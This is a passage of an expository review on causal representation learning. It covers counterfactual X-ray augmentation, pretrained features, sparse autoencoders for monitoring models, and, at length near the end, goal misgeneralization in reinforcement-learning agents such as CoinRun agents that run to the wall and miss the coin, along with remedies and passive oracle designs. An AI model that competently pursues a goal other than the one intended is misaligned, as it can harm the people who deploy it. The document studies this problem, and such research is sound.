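Simulated scenes let researchers compare generated images directly with the true counterfactual. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) reports a pixel error 68.6% lower than CausalVAE's on one task, but 57.9% higher on a seesaw scene than that of ILCM, the method of Brehmer and colleagues. It also warns that pixel error reflects both how well the model draws the image and whether it gets the consequences of the intervention right. A model can lower its error by drawing the background more sharply while still moving the wrong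 object.

### Do such images make classifiers more robust?

A simple program can paste an object onto a new background, as Zaazou and Thomas did, but it cannot change the sex of the patient in an X-ray. A generative model could be useful for that. It may not need to find the one true counterfactual, as long as it changes the misleading variable and preserves the signs of disease.

But the generator learns from the same biased data as the classifier. Monteiro and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits in which each digit had its own narrow range of colours. When they used it to change only the digit, the colour was off by 10.7% of the full range on average, compared with 1.3% after training on randomly coloured digits. Showing the model the rarer combinations more often during training reduced the error to 6.4%. When 1% of the training digits had random colours, doing the same reduced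 it to 2.3%. The generator therefore needs at least a few examples that break the misleading pattern.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested the effect on classifiers for pleural effusion. They selected chest X-rays so that most men in the training set were healthy and most women had an effusion. They then generated one new image for each training image, in proportions that balanced the two sexes. They trained a classifier on the combined set and tested it on real images without this bias.

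They also compared three rules for setting the other variables, such as age and lung volume. The first keeps them fixed, the second updates them according to their correlations, and the third updates only those that the changed variable affects. The table shows the average AUC, in percent, over 21 combinations of bias and share of labelled images. Without any generated images, the average was 78.9.

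| Generated images | Others fixed | Correlations | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals of real images | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Entirely new images | 80.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

Generated images helped, but the direction of the causal arrows hardly affected the average result. Entirely new images worked slightly better than counterfactuals. When all images had labels, the three rules performed similarly. With 95% bias, causal counterfactuals raised the AUC from 81.8 to 84.3. With total bias, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion, no method scored above 52.7, which is barely better than guessing.

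The classifiers also improved on X-rays from a different collection, where causal counterfactuals raised the AUC from 87.3 to 89.7. The direction of the arrows also affected how evenly the classifiers performed across age groups. Under the correlation rule, removing an effusion tends to make the patient younger, because effusions are more common in older people. This rule reduced the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups from 8.7 points to 7.7, while the causal graph reduced it to 6.7 and fixing the other variables reduced it to 6.2. An incorrect causal graph can do harm. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in a model of coloured digits, the model did only as well as the worse of the two simpler rules for each change.

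Xing and colleagues studied a bias that links effusion to the camera view. Patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so they more often lie down for the X-ray, and a classifier may learn to recognize the position instead of the fluid. To detect this, they changed only the view and counted how often the diagnosis changed. The rate rose from 11% without the bias to 47% with the strongest bias, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not clearly reveal the problem. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) also uses generated images to evaluate robustness to irrelevant variables.

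They then added generated X-rays with the opposite view to the training data. Under the strongest bias, this reduced the share of changed diagnoses from 59.3% to 11.5%. Neither repeating the rare combinations nor ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation kept the share this low at every level of bias. This comparison is more demanding than one with no augmentation. But the classifier was both trained and tested on generated changes of view, so it may partly have learned to ignore traces left by the generator. A test on real X-rays in which view and effusion are unrelated would show how much of the improvement carries over.

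## Whether large-scale pretraining makes the approach unnecessary

The chest X-ray generators needed labelled variables and an assumed causal graph. Large pretrained models need neither. Their developers train a network on huge collections of web text or captioned pictures, usually to predict the next word or to match pictures with captions, and then reuse its internal features for other tasks. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, mention a growing but heavily debated belief that such models have somehow learned the true factors behind their data. A sceptic of causal representation learning could build on this belief as follows:

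- Web-scale data already contain many environments and many records of interventions.
- A large model trained on these data learns features that carry over to new conditions.
- Explicit causal structure therefore adds cost without benefit.

### Variety in web data

Web data come from many environments. The photographs were taken in different countries and seasons and with different cameras, and the text describes many experiments. Rajendran and colleagues think the training data of powerful language models are diverse enough to essentially satisfy the core assumptions of their theory.

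Besides varied data, most interventional theorems require a record of which examples come from the same environment, and they require each intervention to change a single mechanism. Web data rarely include such records, although a caption or the preceding text may partly replace them.

A written record of an intervention also differs from interventional data. A language model can learn from a medical article that a drug lowers blood pressure without finding any latent variable in patients' scans. This knowledge helps with actions people have already described. However, a model trained on web pages has only records of other people's interventions, while an agent can carry out new ones.

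More passive data would not fill the gap. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) gives the example of European regions where more storks go with higher birth rates, a correlation that does not reveal what doubling the number of storks would do. A sceptic can fairly reply that the web contains plenty of other information about storks and babies, but that reply is weaker for a new drug or an unfamiliar machine.

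### What ordinary training objectives recover

Some recent proofs support the sceptic by showing that standard training can recover latent variables without any causal constraint. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) studies ordinary classifiers, which learn by minimizing *cross-entropy*, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability.

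They assume that the d latent variables of an image form a point z on a sphere, and that the images of each class c cluster around a centre v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). A larger κ means tighter clusters. If two classes c and k are equally common, their true log-odds are

κ (v_c − v_k) · z.

The classifier computes features f(x) from the image and multiplies them by one weight vector per class, so its log-odds are

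β (w_c − w_k) · f(x),

where β is a scaling factor. A perfect classifier has to match the true log-odds for every pair of classes. With at least d + 1 classes, whose centres differ in all d directions, this is possible only if f(x) is a linear function of z. Time-contrastive learning relies on the same step, with time segments in place of classes.

The result requires every latent direction to help distinguish some classes, so a classifier's features may contain the terrain because cows and camels tend to stand on different ground. Within a class, the latent variables also have to scatter equally in all directions around the centre, which leaves little room for one variable to influence another. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate such assumptions. For example, the result assumes that the latent variables lie on a sphere, but the possible orientations of an object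 do not form a sphere of this kind.

In simulations that met the assumptions and had 100 classes, a linear regression on the features explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten and 82.1% when there were twenty. With much tighter clusters, the figure for five variables fell to 65.5%.

They also trained classifiers on datasets from the disentanglement literature and predicted other factors from the classifiers' features. On real photographs from one dataset, the predictions for two position coordinates correlated with the true values at 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 for predictions from raw pixels. For networks trained on ImageNet, linear models could predict most of the human-annotated properties better than chance. Some properties, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, were predictable even from untrained networks.

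Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a related result for language models. They treat concepts such as topic or sentiment as discrete latent variables, which may cause one another in any way, and show that training on next-word prediction leads approximately to

f(x) = A × [log p(c | x)] + b.

Here x is the preceding text, and the square brackets contain one entry for each combination c of concept values. The result requires, among other things, that the text nearly determines the concepts. The result would explain why a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, can often detect a concept such as the language of a text from a model's internal features. Liu and colleagues report consistent results for three families of language models.

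With 20 yes-or-no concepts, however, the brackets hold more than a million entries, while a typical model has only a few thousand features. The matrix A then cannot be invertible, so the formula alone does not guarantee that every concept can be separated from the rest.

The entries also depend on the training distribution. If a text mentions a pasture and most pastures in the training data had cows, the model's features should reflect a high probability of cows. After the farmer moves the herd to the beach, that probability is too high, even for a model that satisfies the theorem perfectly.

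Both proofs therefore fall short of separate causal variables. The one for classifiers reaches only about the affine grade of recovery.

Li and colleagues use video to explain why a prediction task may not separate the variables. If the variables in a frame depend only on earlier frames, predicting the next frame at least forces the model to keep all the relevant information. If the variables also affect each other within a frame, as the joints of a moving body do, a model can predict well from an entangled representation. It then needs a further constraint to predict the effects of interventions.

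In their experiment on robot videos, next-frame prediction combined with a causal constraint gave an R² of 0.82 but an MCC of only 0.24. Filling in masked parts of the input, another common pretraining task, gave an R² of 0.72 and an MCC of 0.08. They trained these models on the benchmark itself, so the scores do not measure what training on web-scale data would achieve.

### How well the features transfer

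CLIP provided the best early evidence that pretrained features are robust. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP roughly matched a standard classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, and lost much less accuracy than the classifier did on sketches and other unusual images of the same categories.

The background tests of 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to pretraining. CLIP lost much of its accuracy on Agarwal and colleagues' edited pictures, and the bird classifier that Zaazou and Thomas trained on CLIP's features fell well below chance on the hardest combination.

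A small calculation shows how good features can give a result below chance. Let a be 1 for a landbird and −1 for a waterbird, and let b be 1 for land and −1 for water. The pretrained features are (a, 2b), so they contain both facts but encode the background more strongly. In training, a always equals b. The linear classifier with the smallest weights that fits these data has weights (0.2, 0.4), and its output is

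0.2a + 0.8b.

For a landbird on water this equals −0.6, so the classifier calls it a waterbird. Adding a single landbird on water to the training data changes the weights to (1, 0), and the classifier then ignores the background. Real features are noisier and would need more examples, but the calculation supports the sceptic as well as the critic. Pretraining may already provide most of what the classifier needs, and a few counterexamples may be enough for the rest, though somebody still has to find them.

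The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than CLIP but still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

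This is strong evidence that the models are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they are sensitive to changed conditions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each of four answers right, it would get all four right 89% of the time, so random errors alone could produce most of such a drop. Kelly and colleagues also started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the set is harder than everyday use. Only eight of the 544 questions concern causal or counterfactual reasoning. A model that miscounts mugs has a problem with perception, and nothing in the results suggests that a causal graph would fix it.

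### Causal structure inside a pretrained model

A pretrained model might also have learned causal structure that it wasn't trained to output. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) looks for such structure in TabPFN, a network that predicts missing values in tables. The researchers froze the network's early layers and trained a second network, the decoder, to turn their output into a causal graph, using synthetic tables with known graphs. On 500 new tables with 5 to 20 variables, the decoder's graphs were more accurate than those of three established algorithms.

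The result was close to that of AVICI, a network trained specifically for causal discovery, when measured by whether true arrows rank above false ones. But *average precision*, which is more sensitive to false arrows when true ones are rare, fell as the number of variables grew.

The decoder saw correct graphs during training, so it might have worked out the causal structure by itself. To test this, the researchers replaced TabPFN's weights with random ones or with weights deliberately trained to predict worse. Both changes made the predicted graphs less accurate, so pretraining contributed something, although the decoder's design had a comparably strong effect. Layers four to six of twelve gave the best results.

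TabPFN's developers, however, pretrained it entirely on artificial tables generated from structural causal models. The experiment suggests that developers can build causal assumptions into the training data without changing the network's architecture. It does not show that causal structure emerges from web text or photographs. The columns of a table are also variables that somebody has already defined, so the network did not have to find them in pixels.

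Stith and colleagues describe a growing family of models that developers pretrain on many simulated causal problems. A pretrained model can then estimate the effect of a treatment from a new data set without further training. This saves a lot of work, but the estimates still depend on the standard assumptions, including that no unrecorded variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. These models combine large-scale pretraining with causal modelling, so the sceptic's choice between the two looks somewhat artificial.

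### Adding assumptions to pretrained features

Another way to combine the two is to keep the pretrained features and put a causal assumption on top. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* does this for prediction under changed conditions. Its main example is a panel of people who answer moral questions. If 80% of a panel care mainly about outcomes and approve of an action 90% of the time, while the rest approve 20% of the time, overall approval is

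0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

In a panel where the first group makes up only 30%, approval is 41%, because the mix has changed while each kind of person answers as before. The method assumes that, in general, only the mix changes and the label depends on the input and a hidden variable in the same way everywhere. It also assumes that simple functions of the frozen features can express both the mix and the answers. An adversary then varies the mix, and the learner trains for the worst case.

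The researchers tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but usually predicts the wrong label in the test. The method was 76% accurate, while ordinary training, IRM and four other methods scored around 10%. A classifier that relies only on the digit's shape can reach at most about 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong by design. The result shows that explicit assumptions can bring a large benefit when a correlation reverses. On two more realistic image datasets, where the assumption holds only approximately, the method was only competitive with the others.

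Rajendran and colleagues have a different aim, which is to extract particular concepts. They define a concept as a direction a in the latent space, so that the concept's value for an image with latent variables z is s = a · z. A concept such as redness would be one direction. The learner has an unfiltered collection of images and several filtered ones, such as images that are roughly dark red or roughly bright red. If the filter has Gaussian noise with variance σ² and aims at redness b, it multiplies the density of the unfiltered images by a factor proportional to

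exp(−(b − s)² / 2σ²).

For two filters aimed at b1 and b2, the squares of s cancel, and the log-density ratio between the filtered collections is

(b1 − b2) × s / σ² + constant.

A network trained to distinguish the two collections therefore learns redness up to scale and shift, however complicated the pixels are. For n concepts, n + 2 collections, including the unfiltered one, are typically enough, regardless of the number of other latent variables. Learning five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions would therefore take about seven collections, whereas many theorems on full recovery would require around 1,000.

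That answers much of the objection about scale, but filtering is not an intervention. A collection filtered for grass will also contain more cows, and the theorem recovers the amount of grass but not the effect of adding grass.

On artificial data with four concepts, eight latent variables and nonlinear mixing, the method had an R² of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.87. Rajendran and colleagues then applied the idea to LLaMA, a language model from 2023, assuming that pretraining had already learned the latent space. They tried to make the model more truthful by adding a correction to its internal features, based on the differences between true and false answers to the same questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%. An existing version of this technique reached 28.8% and disturbed the model's other predictions less. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept,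 and it does not test whether the theorem's conditions hold inside a language model.

### What sparse autoencoders can identify

The filtering method requires someone to choose the concepts in advance, whereas *sparse autoencoders* search for concepts without labels. They express a pretrained model's internal features as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. The weights on the directions are called the code.

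This kind of sparsity differs from sparse mechanism shift because it favours descriptions in which few concepts are active at once, whether or not those concepts change separately. If every cow in the data stands on grass, a single direction for "cow on grass" gives a sparser description than separate directions for cows and grass. The autoencoder would then merge cows with grass, although it needs to separate them to recognise the cows in the beach photographs.

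Even the dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns can be arbitrary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if retraining it on the same distribution gives almost the same dictionary and codes. The common TopK version, which keeps only the K largest weights, does not meet this standard. Changes to the architecture and regularization improved its stability considerably.

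The paper also shows that two training runs can learn similar dictionaries but produce different codes. For example, if one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and another finds (1, 0) and (1, 0.05), the dictionaries are nearly identical. But the first run represents the feature vector (1, 0.05) as an equal mixture of its two directions, while the second uses only its second direction. A user who monitors a model through these codes would reach different conclusions from the two runs. The theory avoids this by requiring that small groups of directions are never close to redundant.

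Stability is necessary but not sufficient, because an autoencoder could find the same wrong concepts every time. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the autoencoder's output with probes trained on labelled concepts, which should set an upper limit on how well an unsupervised method can perform. However, a successful probe shows only that information about the concept is present. Reizinger and colleagues note that removing a direction that encodes a concept does not necessarily remove the concept from the model's output.

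Moran and Aragam see non-identifiability as a reason to build interpretable models from the start. They add that many methods for explaining a trained model are provably no better than guessing at its behaviour. Their argument is stronger for science, where the goal is to understand the mechanism, than for a product that only has to classify pictures. It also depends on the purpose-built model recovering the right variables, which has been difficult outside simulations.

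### What a fair comparison would require

A fair experiment would compare three methods that start from the same pretrained network and get the same labelled examples, environment records and computing budget. The first would train only a simple classifier on the network's features. The second would use the environment records to add a causal constraint. The third would put the same effort into ordinary remedies, such as random backgrounds or a few counterexamples. The experiment would also include a causal model trained from scratch, to show what pretraining contributes.

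The test scenes should be new, so that they are not in any model's pretraining data, and should come from a system with known variables, such as the light tunnel. Researchers would then change one mechanism, several mechanisms, or the camera, and measure how many new labels each method needs to regain its accuracy. They should also test whether each model can predict the result of an action that was not in its training data, since a classifier can be robust without being able to do this. They should also score how well each method recovered the true variables, to find out whether better recovery leads to fewer errors.

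If the causal constraint reduced the number of labels needed when one mechanism changed but not when many did, this would support the original argument for sparse shifts. If a few counterexamples worked as well as the constraint in every condition, the sceptic would be right about prediction, though not necessarily about the effects of actions.

Several experiments cover parts of this comparison, but none covers all of it. Kostin and colleagues compared ordinary and invariant predictors on the same CLIP features but did not try to recover the variables. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* adds a causal assumption to pretrained features but deliberately avoids separating the latent factors. Li and colleagues measured how well the variables were recovered under different training tasks, but did not use web-scale pretraining or test under changed conditions. In cell biology, researchers tested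 both pretrained and causal models against the additive baseline, but in separate studies with different protocols.

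## Whether causal representations would prevent goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen when the agent relies on the wrong cue, the same error that leads a classifier to give a wrong label. An agent that represented the world as separate causal variables might seem less likely to confuse its goal with something that merely accompanies it.

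### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its reward. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

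Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made this failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Even when trained without such levels, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall, so its behaviour fits "move right" better than "reach the wall". But the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. These estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

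In another game, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept using the corner as a cue until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region during training.

### Imitators that copy the wrong cue

Agents that learn from demonstrations can make a related mistake, taking a correlate of the expert's actions for their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by predicting a person's actions from camera images. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. When the network then drives the car itself, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light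 stays off until it brakes.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on five simulated tasks in which adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input made the imitator perform worse. In Pong, the imitator with this extra input predicted the expert's actions on new demonstrations more accurately but scored fewer points when it played. The usual test on held-out data would therefore have favoured the imitator that played worse.

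Their remedy starts from n separate variables. Each one either influences the expert's action or does not, which gives 2^n possible causal graphs. A single network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, for every graph at once. During training it receives a random list of the variables it may use, and the others are set to zero. The demonstrations alone do not show which list is right, so the method then gathers new evidence in one of two ways:

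- It plays the game with different lists and records the total reward. A regression estimates whether using each variable raises or lowers the reward.
- It asks the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

In two tasks with simple numerical inputs, de Haan and colleagues identified the right causes within tens of games by playing with different lists of possible causes. For three Atari games, they used a variational autoencoder to turn the images into 30 or 50 coordinates. In two of these games, the method then did as well as an imitator that used the same encoder and never received the misleading cue. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

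Another experiment tested whether the variables have to be separate, using a task where a car has to climb a hill. A random rotation mixed the three input variables. After 30 games, the reward was −145 with the mixed variables and −137 with the original ones. After 20 questions to the expert, it was −165 with the mixed variables and −140 with the originals. Separate variables therefore helped, but choosing among them still depended on rewards or on the expert's answers.

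Later methods use other information to make this choice. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading variable is the previous action, so it needs no new interaction with the environment. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human experts looked and trained the imitator's encoder to respond to the same parts of the image. The improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next best method's on Atari games and 76% larger in a driving simulator. The experts' gaze is a clue to which variables matter to them, although they sometimes look at distractions too.

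### Why separate variables do not choose a goal

The brake-light driver drives badly, whereas the CoinRun agent navigates well but goes to the wrong place. The argument that causal representations could help is that an agent with separate variables for the coin and the wall could attach its goal to the coin, while an agent whose only feature mixes the two could not.

To see what is missing, let c be 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 if it reaches the wall and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has learned both variables perfectly and predicts its reward as

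reward = a × c + b × w.

In training, c always equals w, and the reward is 10 when both are 1, so any weights with a + b = 10 fit perfectly. The pair (10, 0) corresponds to the goal "reach the coin", and (0, 10) to "reach the wall". More training levels of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals, because both earn the same reward in all of them.

One level with the coin away from the wall is enough to determine a and b. If the agent earns 10 for reaching the coin but not the wall, then a = 10 and b = 0. An agent with only the feature c + w could not learn this from the level, because it cannot represent the coin alone. Separate variables let an agent use information about its goal, but they do not provide that information.

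Without such a level, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive biases. A learner biased toward small weights would learn a = b = 5, and its agent would collect a displaced coin on the way to the wall. A learner biased toward whatever is easiest to detect might learn to seek the wall. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

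The coin causes the reward and the wall does not, but a causal learner has to discover this from data before it has a reason to prefer the coin. If the coin and the wall always coincide, a model in which the wall causes the reward fits equally well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. This would work only if the relation between coin and wall differed between environments, since otherwise both are invariant predictors.

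The perfect variables are also hard to obtain from such data. CITRIS, for example, cannot separate two objects if the agent always acts on both together. An encoder might learn the difference from other sources, such as unrewarded recordings in which the coin lies in other places, or large-scale pretraining. The agent would then have separate variables but still no evidence about which one to pursue.

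Evidence about the goal can come from sources other than rewards. The instruction "collect the coin" would distinguish the two goals if the agent could connect the word "coin" with the right variable. An agent could also notice when its possible goals require different actions and ask a person which one they intend. Both remedies require the agent to represent the coin separately in some form, so they are perhaps the best argument for causal variables in this setting.

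### What a robust agent must have learned

A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, seems to promise more. It concerns an agent's *regret*, which is how much less it achieves on average than the best possible policy. Roughly, any agent with low regret under a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The theorem makes these assumptions:

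- The environment consists of a fixed set of variables, each with finitely many values, that includes all common causes.
- The goal is a known utility function of the variables and the agent's decision.
- The decision does not affect any of the variables on which the utility depends. This covers a doctor's diagnosis but not a game in which each move changes the next situation.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the variables.
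- The agent has low regret under all *local interventions* and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others.

The agent may know which intervention has taken place. For almost all environments of this kind, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be undetectable.

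The proof treats the agent as a measuring instrument. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient she can't examine. Treatment is worth 1 if the patient is ill and −1 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the best policy is to treat if the probability of illness is above one half. We want to find p, the probability of illness after exposure to a toxin. We tell the doctor that the patient was exposed with probability q and otherwise received a perfect vaccine. The probability of illness is then q × p. If she starts to treat at q = 0.625, we can conclude that

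p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

We can repeat this for patients who were kept away from the toxin. If the result differs from 0.8, exposure affects illness. When p is below one half, we replace the vaccine with an intervention that always causes the illness. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, she may switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so our estimate of p could range from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt similarly prove the general result by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

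"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" presents its theorem as a justification for causal representation learning. But the theorem takes the causal variables as given, whereas the field's main problem is finding them in data such as pixels. It also proves only that someone could work out a causal model from the agent's policies. The agent might store this information without any internal coordinate corresponding to a single variable.

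The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent acquires the right goal. It measures regret by the intended utility, so an agent that ran past displaced coins would have high regret and would not meet the theorem's assumptions. If we instead measured regret by whether the agent reaches the wall, an agent that was very good at reaching the wall could meet them, and it would need a good causal model too. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function of the same variables. The model is therefore as useful for reaching the wall as for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with the wrong goal may do more harm than an incompetent one, so better causal knowledge could make such an agent more harmful.

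The 2024 theorem does not cover CoinRun because the agent's moves affect what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected that their result could be extended to such tasks. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to a class of sequential decisions in 2025. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on worst-case regret with one on average regret and allows agents to act randomly. Even then, an agent's policies do not determine counterfactuals without further assumptions.

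### Agents that can follow many instructions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive their goal as an input. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's success rate is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, its policy determines the probability P of every transition with an error of at most

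√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds as often as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1.

The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot will pull a lever 50 times and has to commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens more than r times, or it opens at most r times. If the robot prefers the first outcome for r up to 29 and the second from 30 onwards, the lever probably opens the door about 60% of the time. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need to know such probabilities, and their policies contain no information about them.

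In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also note that following new instructions requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changed environments. An agent can plan using the probabilities of each possible next state without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

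They describe environment, goal and policy as three quantities, any two of which can help determine the third. A world model alone therefore doesn't determine the goal. Their agents are given the goal, so this ambiguity doesn't arise, whereas the CoinRun agent had to infer its goal from rewards consistent with several goals.

### Finding situations in which the goals differ

If goals misgeneralize because the training data don't separate them, training could search for data that do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 1, and the coin lies away from the wall in 1% of the levels. An agent that always runs to the wall and misses those coins earns 0.99 on average. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it may produce this agent if it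 gets only within 0.01 of the optimum.

*Minimax regret* training instead has an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible. The wall-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in most levels and 1 in those with a displaced coin, so the adversary keeps choosing displaced coins until the agent learns to collect them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, the policy is also within ε of optimal for any new mixture of the available levels.

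In experiments on three maze games, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal unless enough training levels distinguished it from the intended one: about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The best adversarial training method prevented this failure in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But that method used an exact calculation of the best possible reward in each level. In the most complex game, a version that had to estimate this reward from experience did worse than ordinary training.

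The method doesn't use a causal representation, but it assumes that separating levels exist or that the adversary can create them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. When the training data contained no such levels, only an adversary that could create them through its edits helped. A causal representation might help create them, since a system with separate variables for coin and wall could generate levels in which one moves and the other stays. Someone would still have to specify whether the coin or the wall earns the reward.

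### Which cue the agent adopts

Agents do not choose at random among the goals that fit their training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then learned to find a second object. The researchers had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, many of which included colours or shapes absent from training.

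The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In 89.7% of new pairings, a model that gave every object a single score correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually affected their choices more than colour did. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preferred cue differed between the two experiments even though colour and shape are easy to tell apart in both.

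Training history also had a lasting effect. Agents still valued features of their first object after learning to find the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new object, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour with a simple model that represents what the agent values as a few numbers, which change during training. Developers could use such a model to identify wrong goals an agent is likely to learn, although so far it covers only small mazes.

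### Causal models of Atari games

Coinciding variables can also mislead a method that builds an explicit causal model. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to locate the ball from the paddle's position. Its performance then drops if the opponent is hidden. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a method designed to extract the game's true rules. COMET detects the objects on the screen, matches their positions to values in the game's memory, and searches for simple equations that describe how those values change. A language model then labels the variables.

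COMET found the variables that store the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But it also produced an equation that wrongly sets the opponent's paddle speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, because the two speeds are the same most of the time and this equation is simpler than the true rule. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed to check whether it directly affects the paddle's. Even with separate variables for the paddle and ball, the method needed an intervention to find the relation between them.

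COMET also relies on reading the game's memory, and a robot in a kitchen would have no equivalent to read. Dillies and colleagues did not train an agent on the extracted models, so their claim that such models help agents avoid shortcuts remains untested.

A more direct test would be to train some CoinRun agents on separate variables and others on mixed variables, with displaced coins in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 2% of the levels. If the agents with separate variables needed far fewer displaced coins to learn to pursue the coin, causal representations would have a clear practical benefit. At 0%, any advantage would have to come from the learner's preferences or other information about the goal.

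### A world model without a goal

Another response is to build a world model and give it no goal. Richens and colleagues mention safety proposals for passive "oracles", which answer questions instead of acting. In one such design, one component generates causal explanations of the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of a given answer. Neither component receives a reward for changing the world.

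The system would also keep several explanations if the data fit them equally well. After the original CoinRun training, it could assign similar probabilities to "the coin earns the reward" and "the wall earns the reward", and a person could then decide which levels to try next. Given the same probabilities, a cautious agent could collect the coin and then continue to the wall, though this works only if the possible goals do not conflict.

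Such a system could also check the plans of a separate agent and block any that are too likely to cause harm. People would still have to define harm. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for ways to achieve a goal and carries out the answers. The goal would then come from whoever wrote the program.
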